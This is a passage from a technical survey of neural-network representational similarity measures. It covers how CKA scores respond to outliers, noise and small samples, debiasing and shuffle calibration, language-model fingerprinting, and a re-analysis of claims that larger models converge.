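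This fall in CKA is reasonable for a measure of geometry, because the shift turns what was almost one cloud of points into two. In 1,000 dimensions, two points in the same cube are typically 12.9 apart. Two points in different cubes are typically 13.0 apart before the shift and 16.4 apart after a shift of 10. Davari and colleagues consider the fall surprising because points within each cube keep their positions relative to one another and the cubes remain separate, but the cubes were hardly separate before the shift.

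### Heatmaps made to order

CKA can also be high between layers that are not equally useful. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on the same images with random labels, and one with no training. Their early layers had fairly high CKA with one another across five random seeds, but the filters looked very different, and linear probes showed that the features weren't equally useful for classification. This result does not depend on the theorem. The scores are probably high because early layers stay close to the pixels, and even random filters preserve much of the similarity between images. If so, CKA may describe the geometry correctly without measuring what the layers learned.

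The next experiment changed the heatmap directly. Starting from a trained network, Davari and colleagues continued training with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij}-T_{ij}\right)$$

The first term penalises any departure from the original network's outputs. In the second term, M is the network's current CKA heatmap and T is the target heatmap. The weight λ shrinks whenever validation accuracy drops by more than a set tolerance and grows otherwise. The table gives accuracy on test images, in per cent.

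| Network and measure | Original | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Image network, RBF CKA | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

RBF CKA replaces the inner products with a similarity that decreases with distance, at a rate set by a width σ. The results in the table use a σ of 0.8 times the median distance between points.

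Raising the scores reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Lowering all of them reduced the vision transformer's accuracy by 3.5 points, possibly because its shortcut connections keep neighbouring layers similar. Davari and colleagues also manipulated the scores to produce heatmaps resembling a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, using networks with accuracies between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent.

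They also removed the blocks from the heatmaps of wide networks by retraining residual networks two, four and five times the standard width to match the heatmap of a standard-width one. Accuracy changed from 93.9 to 93.3 per cent, from 93.7 to 94.1 and from 93.7 to 93.2, respectively. The new heatmaps still resembled the target on microscope images of tissue, which were not used in the optimisation. These experiments already used an unbiased estimate of HSIC, so using one does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

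The manipulated networks also performed about as well as the original on corrupted images, which supports the claim that they behave alike, though equal accuracy does not prove it. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions, the original image network averaged 66.0 per cent accuracy and the manipulated versions between 65.5 and 66.0 per cent.

The loss did not specify how the activations should change, but the optimisation produced a subset translation. When Davari and colleagues used PCA to plot the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all been made similar, a group of points from a single class had moved far away from all the other points.

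### Does a low score mean CKA is wrong?

The case against CKA is that someone can greatly change the score while hardly changing the network's behaviour. *Contravariance Theory* raises the same objection about rescaled and duplicated units, and proposes converting both networks to a common set of coordinates before comparing them. Under the paper's conditions, the resulting score is exactly 1.

In CKA's defense, these manipulations do alter the geometry. Every useful measure has to respond to some changes, and nobody has claimed that CKA ignores translations of a subset of points. Whether the response is an error depends on what the score is used for. A low score correctly indicates that the activations are arranged differently, but it is a poor guide to whether the same classifier could use both sets. Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to discredit linear CKA, and that some of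 the changes they study may not arise in many applications. They urge most caution when nobody controlled how a model was produced, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

Small perturbations, by contrast, should change CKA only slightly. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *POUR*, a method for making an image network forget a class, to justify using CKA as their measure. If each unit's activations are stretched by a different factor, and the largest factor is less than 1+ε times the smallest, CKA between the original and stretched versions differs from 1 by an amount of order ε. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a sharper result for any small perturbation, in which the first-order terms cancel and the score drops only with the square of the change. A perturbation of 1 per cent should therefore lower CKA by something like 0.0001.

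These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers changes that are small relative to the whole activation matrix. An outlier moved by 45 times the typical length of an activation vector is only one row in 10,000, but it accounts for about a sixth of the matrix's total squared activation, so moving it can change CKA a lot. CKA changes little when every activation shifts slightly, which also means it can miss small changes that matter, such as the removal of low-variance components.

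According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, random disagreement between two networks' distances also has only a second-order effect on CKA, but systematic distortion has a larger one. If two networks rank all the distances between inputs in the same order but one stretches the long distances, they agree perfectly on nearest neighbours. They can still score below a CKA threshold, however many inputs the researcher adds.

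Enough noise can change a CKA score as drastically as an outlier can. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong, irrelevant noise. If the shared signal has k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA falls to at most the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$. For 25 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is 0.05.

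### Outliers in ordinary language models

None of these studies measured how often training produces shifts large enough to distort a CKA score. Dominant images show that it happens in large image networks, and language models also have outliers. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports one from a comparison of pairs of related words. The researchers averaged the activations of all the tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) to get one vector per input. In models that read from left to right, the cosine similarity was then about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs, because a single token near the start had activations so large that it determined the average regardless of the content. They excluded the first token before computing CKA and the other similarity measures.

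This outlier raised the similarity because both representations share it, whereas Davari and colleagues' outliers lowered it because they were not shared. Centring partly protects CKA from shared outliers, unlike cosine similarity, by removing anything identical across all inputs. But averaging divides the large activation by the number of tokens, so short inputs would keep more of it than long ones. Centring would not remove that variation, and CKA could end up comparing little besides input length.

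*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares language models' activations on clean and altered text. It takes a different precaution, citing Davari and colleagues, and removes the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA. This is simple, but it picks out individual units, so the result is no longer independent of rotation. The study also ranks the units by variance on clean text alone, so a unit that becomes extreme only after the text changes would stay in the comparison.

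### Other kernels and rank-based measures

A narrow RBF kernel can make CKA insensitive to the shift, but it can hide differences between datasets. In the two-cube experiment, RBF CKA also dropped below 0.2, but the shift had no effect when σ was 0.2 times the median distance. At that width, two points a median distance apart have a similarity of about 0.000004. In 1,000 dimensions nearly all distances are close to the median, so the kernel treats each point as similar only to itself, and CKA would be close to 1 for almost any pair of datasets. Davari and colleagues warn that such a narrow kernel may capture only trivial relationships.

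RBF CKA at the same narrow width also needs more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly drew subsets of images and recomputed the similarities between vision models. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images per subset, while RBF CKA still varied slightly more with 30,000.

Procrustes distance, which Davari and colleagues recommend as an additional measure, does not solve the outlier problem either. In its angular version, the argument behind the theorem gives a limiting cosine of

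$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\cdot\frac{\lVert m_S\rVert}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}}$$

For one outlier among 10,000 inputs this is 0.01, an angle of 89.4 degrees, where 90 is the maximum.

Another relative of CKA leaves out the normalisation. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=h_{KK}+h_{LL}-2h_{KL}$$

where each h is an HSIC value, as in the formula for CKA. They prove a limit on the error of its estimate from a sample of inputs and units, and the limit does not worsen as the inputs become more complex. It does depend on the fourth power of the activations. An input with activations 30 times the usual size can raise that quantity by a factor of 810,000, so the guarantee is weakest in the presence of outliers. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that their distance is generally better than other measures.

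In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) achieve resistance to outliers by discarding the sizes of distances. For each set of three inputs, their Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) records whether the first is closer to the second or the third. The score is the share of triplets on which both representations agree, so unrelated representations score about 0.5. Networks A and B score 0.67. The related Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) compares the distance within one pair of inputs with the distance within a separate pair.

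Soares and colleagues tested these measures on 1,000 artificial points in 50 dimensions and on 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. In each set, they moved 2 per cent of the points in random directions. As the shifts grew, CKA fell almost to 0, SVCCA fell less, and TSI and QSI stayed high. Neighbour overlap also fell almost to 0, which is surprising because it ignores how far away a point is. The researchers traced this to choosing neighbours by inner product. A point with huge activations has a large inner product with many others, so it counts as their neighbour. If neighbours were chosen by ordinary distance, a remote point would be a neighbour of very few others.

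TSI is stable because a triplet can change only if at least one of its inputs moves. If 2 per cent of inputs move, about 94 per cent of triplets (0.98³) are unaffected, so a representation compared with its altered copy scores at least 0.94. With one outlier among 10,000 inputs, the minimum TSI is 0.9997, whereas the CKA limit is 0.0005.

The guaranteed minimum TSI falls to 0.73 when a tenth of the inputs move, such as one CIFAR-10 class, and to 0.125 when half of them move, as in the two-cube experiment. The guarantee is also a drawback if the rare inputs are the ones of interest, because a network could completely scramble its responses to 2 per cent of inputs and TSI would still be at least 0.94.

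## Noise and too few inputs: comparing language models by similarity

CKA can mislead even when no input is an outlier. Two unrelated representations can look almost identical when compared on too few inputs, and enough noise can hide the similarity between two representations of the same thing. False similarity matters a good deal in model fingerprinting, where researchers use similarity to judge whether one language model derives from another.

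### Fingerprinting language models

Large language models are expensive to train but easy to copy. Someone who obtains a model's weights without permission can train them a little further, delete some of them or reorder the units, and release the result as a new model. A fingerprint is a property of the original that survives such changes and that unrelated models lack. Fingerprints taken from the weights work well until heavy retraining or deletion changes the weights too much. Other methods compare activations, often with CKA because it ignores the order of the units. One such method, REEF, runs 200 prompts through both models and treats a CKA below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated.

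In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed linear CKA between pairs of unrelated Gaussian random matrices, which should score low, for many combinations of n inputs and d units. The score depended strongly on both n and d, and approached 1 when d was much larger than n. With 200 inputs and 8,192 units, it was 0.976, while a debiased version of CKA gave 0.001.

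### Why unrelated representations score d/(n+d)

Suppose every cell of X and Y is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A diagonal cell of $K=XX^\top$ is the squared length of one input's activations, which is close to d. An off-diagonal cell is the inner product of two unrelated rows, which has mean 0 and variance d. The same holds for L.

The numerator of CKA adds up the products $K_{ij}L_{ij}$. Off the diagonal, these products are negative as often as positive and cancel on average. On the diagonal, every product is about d², so the total is about nd². In the denominator each matrix multiplies itself, so the off-diagonal cells are squares and cannot cancel. There are about n² of them, and each adds about d. Therefore

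$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

The score is about 0.5 when d equals n, and about 0.89 when d is eight times n. Tang and colleagues' 0.976 is 8,192/8,392.

| Inputs (n) | d = 1,024 | d = 4,096 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

To get the baseline below 0.05 for a layer of 4,096 units, a researcher would need about 78,000 inputs. When the two representations have different widths, the baseline is

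$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+n/d_X\right)\left(1+n/d_Y\right)}}$$

so a wide layer looks more similar to everything than a narrow one does. A heatmap of layers with different widths can therefore show a trend that reflects only the number of units.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe showed this in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 units. By the formula, standard CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. In the experiment, standard CKA rose with the number of units, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

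They found the same problem in real data when they compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. As a control, they shuffled the rows of the brain data, so that the response to one photograph lined up with the network's activations for another. For magnetic recordings (MEG), standard CKA was the same with and without shuffling. For fMRI scans, which measure blood flow, it was only slightly higher with the rows in the correct order. In both cases the scores rose over the layers of the networks, which would look like a real result without the shuffled control. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. With the rows in the correct order, it showed a small positive similarity for fMRI and none for MEG.

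### Removing the bias

The bias comes from multiplying each input's similarity to itself in one network by its similarity to itself in the other. The unbiased estimator of HSIC leaves these products out:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right]$$

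Here $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the similarity matrices with zeros on the diagonal. The first term adds up the off-diagonal products. The other two subtract the means, as H does in the usual formula, but without using any input's similarity to itself. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula by averaging over groups of two, three and four inputs in which no input appears twice.

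Debiased CKA uses this estimate for all three HSIC values. It gave the score of −0.04 for the four pictures. It can range from −1 to 1, so small negative values are normal for unrelated representations. Debiased CKA can still be biased, because it divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA or squared Procrustes distance can be unbiased in general.

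The remaining bias is usually small. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports that debiased CKA for shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054 in a check with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 to 2,048 units. The baseline for standard CKA on Gaussian data of that size is between 0.04 and 0.08. Researchers can also shuffle the inputs many times and use the resulting scores to correct any measure. Gröger and colleagues found that this method agrees closely with debiased CKA.

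### Unrelated models that still score high

Fingerprinting remained unreliable after debiasing. Tang and colleagues ran 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, through seven openly available language models, none derived from another. Debiased CKA between the models ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, with an average of 0.69, so every pair was above REEF's threshold of 0.5.

Tang and colleagues then kept the seven designs but replaced all the weights with random ones. Most pairs now scored between 0.31 and 0.54, with an average of 0.46. The difference suggests that training made the models more alike, as they conclude. But the average was still well above zero, even though these networks had learned nothing. As in untrained image networks, random layers can preserve some of the similarity between inputs, such as questions that share words.

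Tang and colleagues also reran REEF on 14 models, using the base version of each of the seven and a version trained to follow instructions. Two versions of the same model counted as related.

| Pairs | Standard CKA (average) | Debiased CKA (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | 0.718 | 0.646 |
| Related models | 0.843 | 0.801 |

The scores of the two groups overlapped under both estimators. After debiasing, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 with an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-7b, and only 0.674 with its own instruction-following version.

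With 200 inputs and thousands of units, the Gaussian formula gives a baseline of around 0.95, so it may seem odd that debiasing lowered the averages by less than 0.1. The reason is that real activations vary mostly along a few directions. If the eigenvalues are unequal, the derivation above goes through with the participation ratio γ in place of d, and the baseline becomes b = γ/(n+γ). For two representations whose true CKA is c, the standard score is then roughly

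$$c+(1-c)\,b$$

Both rows of the table imply a b of about 0.2, which corresponds to about 50 effective dimensions. The calculation is rough because it uses averages and assumes that all inputs produce activations of similar size, but it suggests that d/(n+d) is close to a worst case for a real language model. It also suggests that most of the similarity REEF measured between unrelated models was genuine, although similarity that independent models share is not useful for fingerprinting.

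Tang and colleagues instead propose comparing how a representation changes from layer to layer. Their fingerprint records how strongly each layer changes the representation, how that change differs between neighbouring layers, and how far the representation has moved from its starting point. They report that it reliably separates related from unrelated models, including after fine-tuning, pruning and merging with other models.

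### Recording only some of the units

Too few inputs raise the standard score, but too few units lower the debiased one. Chun and colleagues studied this problem for brain recordings, where electrodes pick up a small fraction of the neurons in a region. If a researcher records Q units from each of two populations, and both have participation ratio γ, the debiased score is on average about

$$\frac{Q}{Q+\gamma-1}\times\text{true CKA}$$

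With 200 recorded units and 300 effective dimensions, two perfectly aligned populations score about 0.40.

The cause is similar to that of the bias from the inputs. The denominator of CKA compares each set of units with itself, so it includes products of each unit with itself, which inflate the total. The numerator isn't inflated because it compares two different sets of units and has no such products. Chun and colleagues' estimator also leaves out the products of a unit with itself.

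To test it, they used recordings from two monkeys, each with about 1,000 electrodes across three visual areas. They split the electrodes in one area of one monkey into two separate groups and compared them. The true CKA should be 1 on average, since both groups sample the same area. The standard and debiased scores were well below 1 and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the corrected score stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two monkeys, the corrected score fell from about 0.6 in V1, the earliest area, to 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT, the latest.

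Chun and colleagues also dispute Murphy and colleagues' claim that debiasing makes CKA independent of the number of units. Random matrices have a true CKA of 0, and multiplying 0 by any factor leaves it at 0, so a test on such matrices cannot reveal the shrinkage.

This correction is harder to justify for artificial networks, because researchers can usually record every unit in a layer. Treating those units as a sample from some larger population changes what the estimator measures. The correction makes more sense for electrode recordings, or for a random subset of a layer's units, than for a whole layer. When Gröger and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial data with 1,024 inputs, it stayed near its maximum whenever the two representations shared a signal, far above debiased CKA. With no shared signal, it varied widely around zero.

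### Noise in the activations

A trained network is normally deterministic, so the same input produces the same activations every time. Noise can still enter, for example through dropout, which switches off units at random, or through activity unrelated to the task. Independent noise of this kind lowers CKA between otherwise identical representations.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* analyses the problem because it would have undermined the study's method. The researchers wanted recurrent networks to solve familiar tasks in new ways, so they penalised similarity to a reference network. If they had measured similarity with CKA, a network could have lowered the penalty by adding strong irrelevant activity in other dimensions while keeping the old solution.

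Let K be the centred similarity matrix of the clean network, whose signal has k dimensions. If the noise has many dimensions, the noise vectors for different inputs have about the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another. As the noise grows, the noisy network's similarity matrix therefore approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and CKA approaches

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,K}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert K\rVert_F}=\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{n}}\le\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

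This bound gives the earlier figure of 0.05 for 25 dimensions and 10,000 inputs. Even that 0.05 comes from the diagonal, so debiased CKA would fall to about 0. Adding inputs lowers the bound and cannot restore the signal.

The limit applies only when the noise is extremely strong. For weaker noise, the same algebra gives a debiased score of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2\,\gamma_{\text{signal}}/\gamma_{\text{noise}}}}$$

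where r is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the signal. For a signal with 25 effective dimensions, the scores are as follows.

| Noise variance ÷ signal variance | Noise spread over 4,096 dimensions | Noise confined to 25 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

CKA tolerates noise well when it is spread across many dimensions, because many weak components contribute little to a sum of squared eigenvalues. Noise concentrated in a few dimensions distorts CKA far more.

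Other measures respond differently. The recurrent-network study estimates that RSA, when defined as the cosine similarity between matrices of squared distances, falls to the order of 1/n. But the numerator and denominator in its formula both grow as n², so the cosine would instead level off at the average squared distance divided by the root mean square of the squared distances, or about 0.96 for a Gaussian signal with 25 equal dimensions. That high score would be just as uninformative, since it reflects only that distances are positive. Using a correlation instead of the cosine removes the problem.

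Linear regression can recover the clean representation perfectly from the noisy one, because it can ignore the units that carry only noise. Predicting the noisy representation from the clean one explains only k/n of the variance. With at least as many units as inputs, however, a regression can fit almost anything, so researchers should test it on held-out inputs.

Noise can also be correlated across units, as when a whole brain region briefly becomes more active. Xiong and colleagues found that such noise biases the usual estimate of their distance between representations, and that the bias grows with the correlation. They removed the bias at every level of correlation they tested by recording the responses to each input twice and combining the two recordings so that noise is never multiplied by noise from the same recording.

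### Noise in the training data

Noise during training is different because it can change what a network learns. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate, noisy datasets and compared their hidden layers. "Sample size" in the title means the number of training examples. They always compared the simulated networks on the same 10,000 test inputs, so the bias from too few inputs does not affect the result.

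Their similarity measure is how much knowing that two inputs are very close in one representation helps in guessing how close they are in the other. It is 0 when knowing this does not help. They did not use CKA, which they consider unsuitable for strongly curved representations.

In the simplest case, the correct output is a weighted sum of 200 input values plus random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. The student is a linear network with one hidden layer, whose representation in effect collapses to a single direction. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input values. Umar and Laio prove that the directions found by two such students have a correlation of

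$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+1/(\alpha-1)}&\alpha>1\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+1/(1-\alpha)}&\alpha<1\end{cases}$$

Their measure of alignment rises with ρ. With an SNR of 5, ρ is 0.36 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 at α = 1, and rises to 0.83 at α = 2 and 0.98 at α = 10. At α = 1 there are just enough examples for each student to fit its data exactly, including its own noise. The proof assumes that both datasets vary along the same directions and that training starts from small weights, but simulations closely matched its predictions.

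Nonlinear networks showed the same pattern, except that their alignment did not fall to zero. Umar and Laio also trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and replaced some of the labels with random ones. Alignment decreased with more random labels, and it dipped again near the point where the networks could just fit their training data.

A low similarity score in these experiments is a valid finding, because the networks did learn different things, but it is a poor guide to how well they perform. When α was above 1, linear networks trained with different amounts of noise predicted about equally well but differed in how well their representations aligned. When α was well below 1, the networks with more closely aligned representations sometimes made worse predictions.

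### Adding noise to weights and inputs

Researchers can test how much noise a similarity matrix can withstand by adding noise in steps. Truong and Hasson (2025) did this in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, using small image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The last hidden layer had 121 units, connected to ten outputs, one per class. Truong and Hasson treated each class's 121 weights as its prototype and computed a ten-by-ten matrix of similarities between the classes.

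They added Gaussian noise to the weights at four strengths, recomputed the matrix 100 times at each, and measured its cosine similarity with the original. Training had encouraged neighbouring units to have similar incoming weights in one group of networks and similar activations in a second group. The control networks had neither constraint. The matrices changed least in the first group and most in the controls. On MNIST, the noise lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent in the first group and 10 to 20 per cent in the second.

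The ranking held on both datasets, but it is based on the weights of one layer, not on responses to images. If the noise had the same absolute size in every network, networks with larger weights would also have an advantage. Truong and Hasson added noise to the images too, at five strengths, but they measured only its effect on accuracy, not on the similarity matrix.

### Checking for sampling error and noise

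Repeated subsampling shows how much a score depends on the particular inputs. The researcher draws many random subsets, recomputes the score on each and reports the spread. A narrow spread does not rule out bias, since two unrelated Gaussian representations with 200 inputs and 8,192 units would score about 0.98 on every draw.

The subsets should contain no repeated inputs. A bootstrap sample of n inputs, which allows repeats, contains on average n − 1 ordered pairs of identical inputs off the diagonal of the similarity matrix, almost as many as the n cells on the diagonal. Debiased CKA removes the diagonal but not these duplicates, so the bootstrap brings back nearly all the bias.

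Plotting the score against the number of inputs, n, reveals the bias. If the true CKA is 0.65 and there are 50 effective dimensions, the standard score is about 0.83 with 50 inputs, 0.72 with 200 and 0.67 with 1,000. A score that is still falling at the largest n is too high, while debiased CKA should stay level apart from random variation. When only some of the units are recorded, it is also useful to plot the score against the number of units. Chun and colleagues compared recordings from V4 and IT with image networks and found that neither the standard nor the debiased score had levelled off, even with every electrode included.

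Neither curve can correct a biased choice of inputs or units. *Contravariance Theory* shows that random sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but a score from a biased sample still settles on the wrong value. If all the electrodes sit in one patch of cortex where neurons have similar functions, repeating the measurement will reduce the noise but not the bias.

Split-half reliability measures how closely the maps from two halves of the same data agree. *Geometric Stability* (2026) divides a layer's units at random into two halves, computes a distance matrix from each and correlates the two, then averages over 30 random splits. Across 15 models and two image datasets, using 400 inputs instead of 1,600 changed the result by only 0.0115 on average, which suggests that this check needs few inputs.

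High split-half reliability means that the same structure is present throughout the layer. Low reliability may come from noise or from different units encoding different properties. Network A in the four-picture example has no noise, but its two units encode different properties, so the distances from the two halves correlate at −0.5.

A noise ceiling is the highest score that a perfect match could reach with noisy measurements. Neuroscientists usually estimate it from the brain data alone. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, point out that networks also vary from one random seed to the next. If $r_{xx}$ is the correlation between networks trained from different seeds and $r_{yy}$ is the correlation between repeated brain measurements, they set the ceiling at

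$$\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the ceiling is 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then point to a real difference between network and brain, but a correlation of 0.6 would be inconclusive, because noise alone could explain why it is below 1.

The formula is for correlations between dimensions the researcher has already matched, so it does not apply directly to CKA. Chen and Bonner tested it on simulated data with known similarity, then compared the simulations with real image networks and fMRI scans. Similarity between the networks and the brain fell quickly from the strongest components to the weaker ones. Many of the weaker components were still reliable in both, so noise cannot explain all of the mismatch.

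## Do larger models converge? Similarity scores against a chance baseline

Standard CKA scores are higher for wide layers than for narrow ones, even when the representations are unrelated. This bias complicates the well-known claim that neural networks become more alike as they become more capable. Larger models usually have wider layers, and the original comparisons used only about a thousand inputs.

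### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argue that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one representation. They reason that pictures and sentences are two views of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive at a similar statistical model of that world. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

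Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the project to early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Researchers could see that larger networks trained on more data did better at many tasks, but did not know why. Most earlier work on representational similarity covered only vision models.

The evidence that drew the most attention compares vision models with language models. The vision model gets a picture and the language model gets its caption, so row i of both activation matrices corresponds to the same picture–caption pair, and the usual similarity measures apply. The original study used 1,024 pairs from a dataset built from Wikipedia, compared the layers of the two models and reported the highest score. The scores, mainly mKNN with k = 10, were higher for more capable language models.

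Convergence means that models become more alike as they get larger. A vision model and a language model can be more alike than chance even if larger models are no more alike than smaller ones.

### Why larger models score higher by chance

Gröger and colleagues identify two reasons why scores could rise with size even if the models had nothing in common.

The first is width. With 1,024 inputs, the models in this comparison have between 0.19 and 8 units per input. For Gaussian data, the formula for unequal widths gives a vision layer of 1,024 units a baseline CKA of 0.50 with a language layer of the same width, and 0.67 with one of 8,192 units. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives an exact result for any data. If a researcher shuffles the pairing of the inputs in every possible way, the average CKA is

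$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\,\gamma_Y}}{n-1}$$

where γ is the participation ratio of each representation on those n inputs. Width therefore matters only so far as it adds effective dimensions.

Other measures behave differently when the representations are unrelated, as Gröger and colleagues found in simulations:

| Measure | Chance score as layers get wider |
|---|---|
| Linear and RBF CKA | rises |
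| Procrustes (converted to a similarity) | rises |
| CCA | peaks when there are about as many units as inputs, then falls |
| SVCCA | barely changes |
| RSA | stays near 0 |
| mKNN | stays at k/(n − 1) |

The mKNN baseline is the expected share of neighbours in common when the pairing is random. An input's k neighbours in one representation are then a random selection from the other n − 1 inputs, so each has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among the k neighbours in the other representation. The baseline is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. The researcher can choose k and keep it fixed, but a layer's width is part of the model.

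The second reason is depth. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 offer 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 100. If μ is the average chance score, σ bounds the size of its upward fluctuations and M is the number of pairs, Gröger and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{maximum}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant C, which can be 3. The limit holds even when neighbouring layers resemble each other, although the real inflation is then smaller. In a simulation with eight units per input, they gave two models independent random layers and increased the depth from 2 layers each to 128. The number of pairs rose from 4 to 16,384, and the highest CKA rose with it.

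The size of this effect depends on σ, which can be small. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that the debiased CKA of shuffled data has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. If the scores were independent and roughly normal, the highest score among 16,384 pairs would average only about 0.005. Searching is a bigger problem with standard CKA, because layers differ in their baselines and the highest score tends to come from pairs with high baselines.

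### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by repeating the whole analysis on shuffled data:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture goes with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
3. Recompute every pair of layers and record the highest score again.
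4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold.
6. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Scores below the threshold also become 0.

With τ for the threshold, the last step is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

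Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between a model's own layers. Separate shuffles would make the layer pairs more independent than they really are, which would usually set the threshold too high. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because scores calibrated that way still rose with depth in the simulation with random layers.

The four pictures from the first section can be shuffled into only 24 orders, so we can try them all on a single pair of layers. The CKA between networks A and B is 1 in four of the orders, 0.94 in four, 0.47 in four, 0.24 in eight and 0.06 in four. The average is 0.49, so the real score of 0.47 is no better than chance. Subtracting the average and rescaling gives −0.04, the same as debiased CKA. No score could pass the test with so few inputs, because one order in six gives a CKA of 1.

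A larger example with invented numbers shows how calibration can change a trend. A researcher compares a small and a large language model with the same vision model and shuffles the inputs 500 times. The threshold is the 476th lowest of the 501 scores, counting the unshuffled one.

| Comparison | Highest score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, CKA | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
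| Large model, CKA | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Small model, mKNN | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.09 |
| Large model, mKNN | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.15 |

The large model has a higher CKA than the small model, but its threshold is also higher, so its calibrated score is slightly lower. The small model's calibrated score, for example, is (0.40 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.25. The mKNN threshold is tiny and the same for both models, so calibration hardly affects the mKNN comparison.

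The procedure takes little compute for most measures, because shuffling reorders the similarity matrix without changing its values. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, which took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA on an old graphics card. On unrelated artificial data, the method found a similarity at most 5 per cent of the time, as it should.

### The re-analysis

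Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison on 1,024 image–text pairs. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision transformers, giving 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between its score and the language model's ability rank.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
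|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
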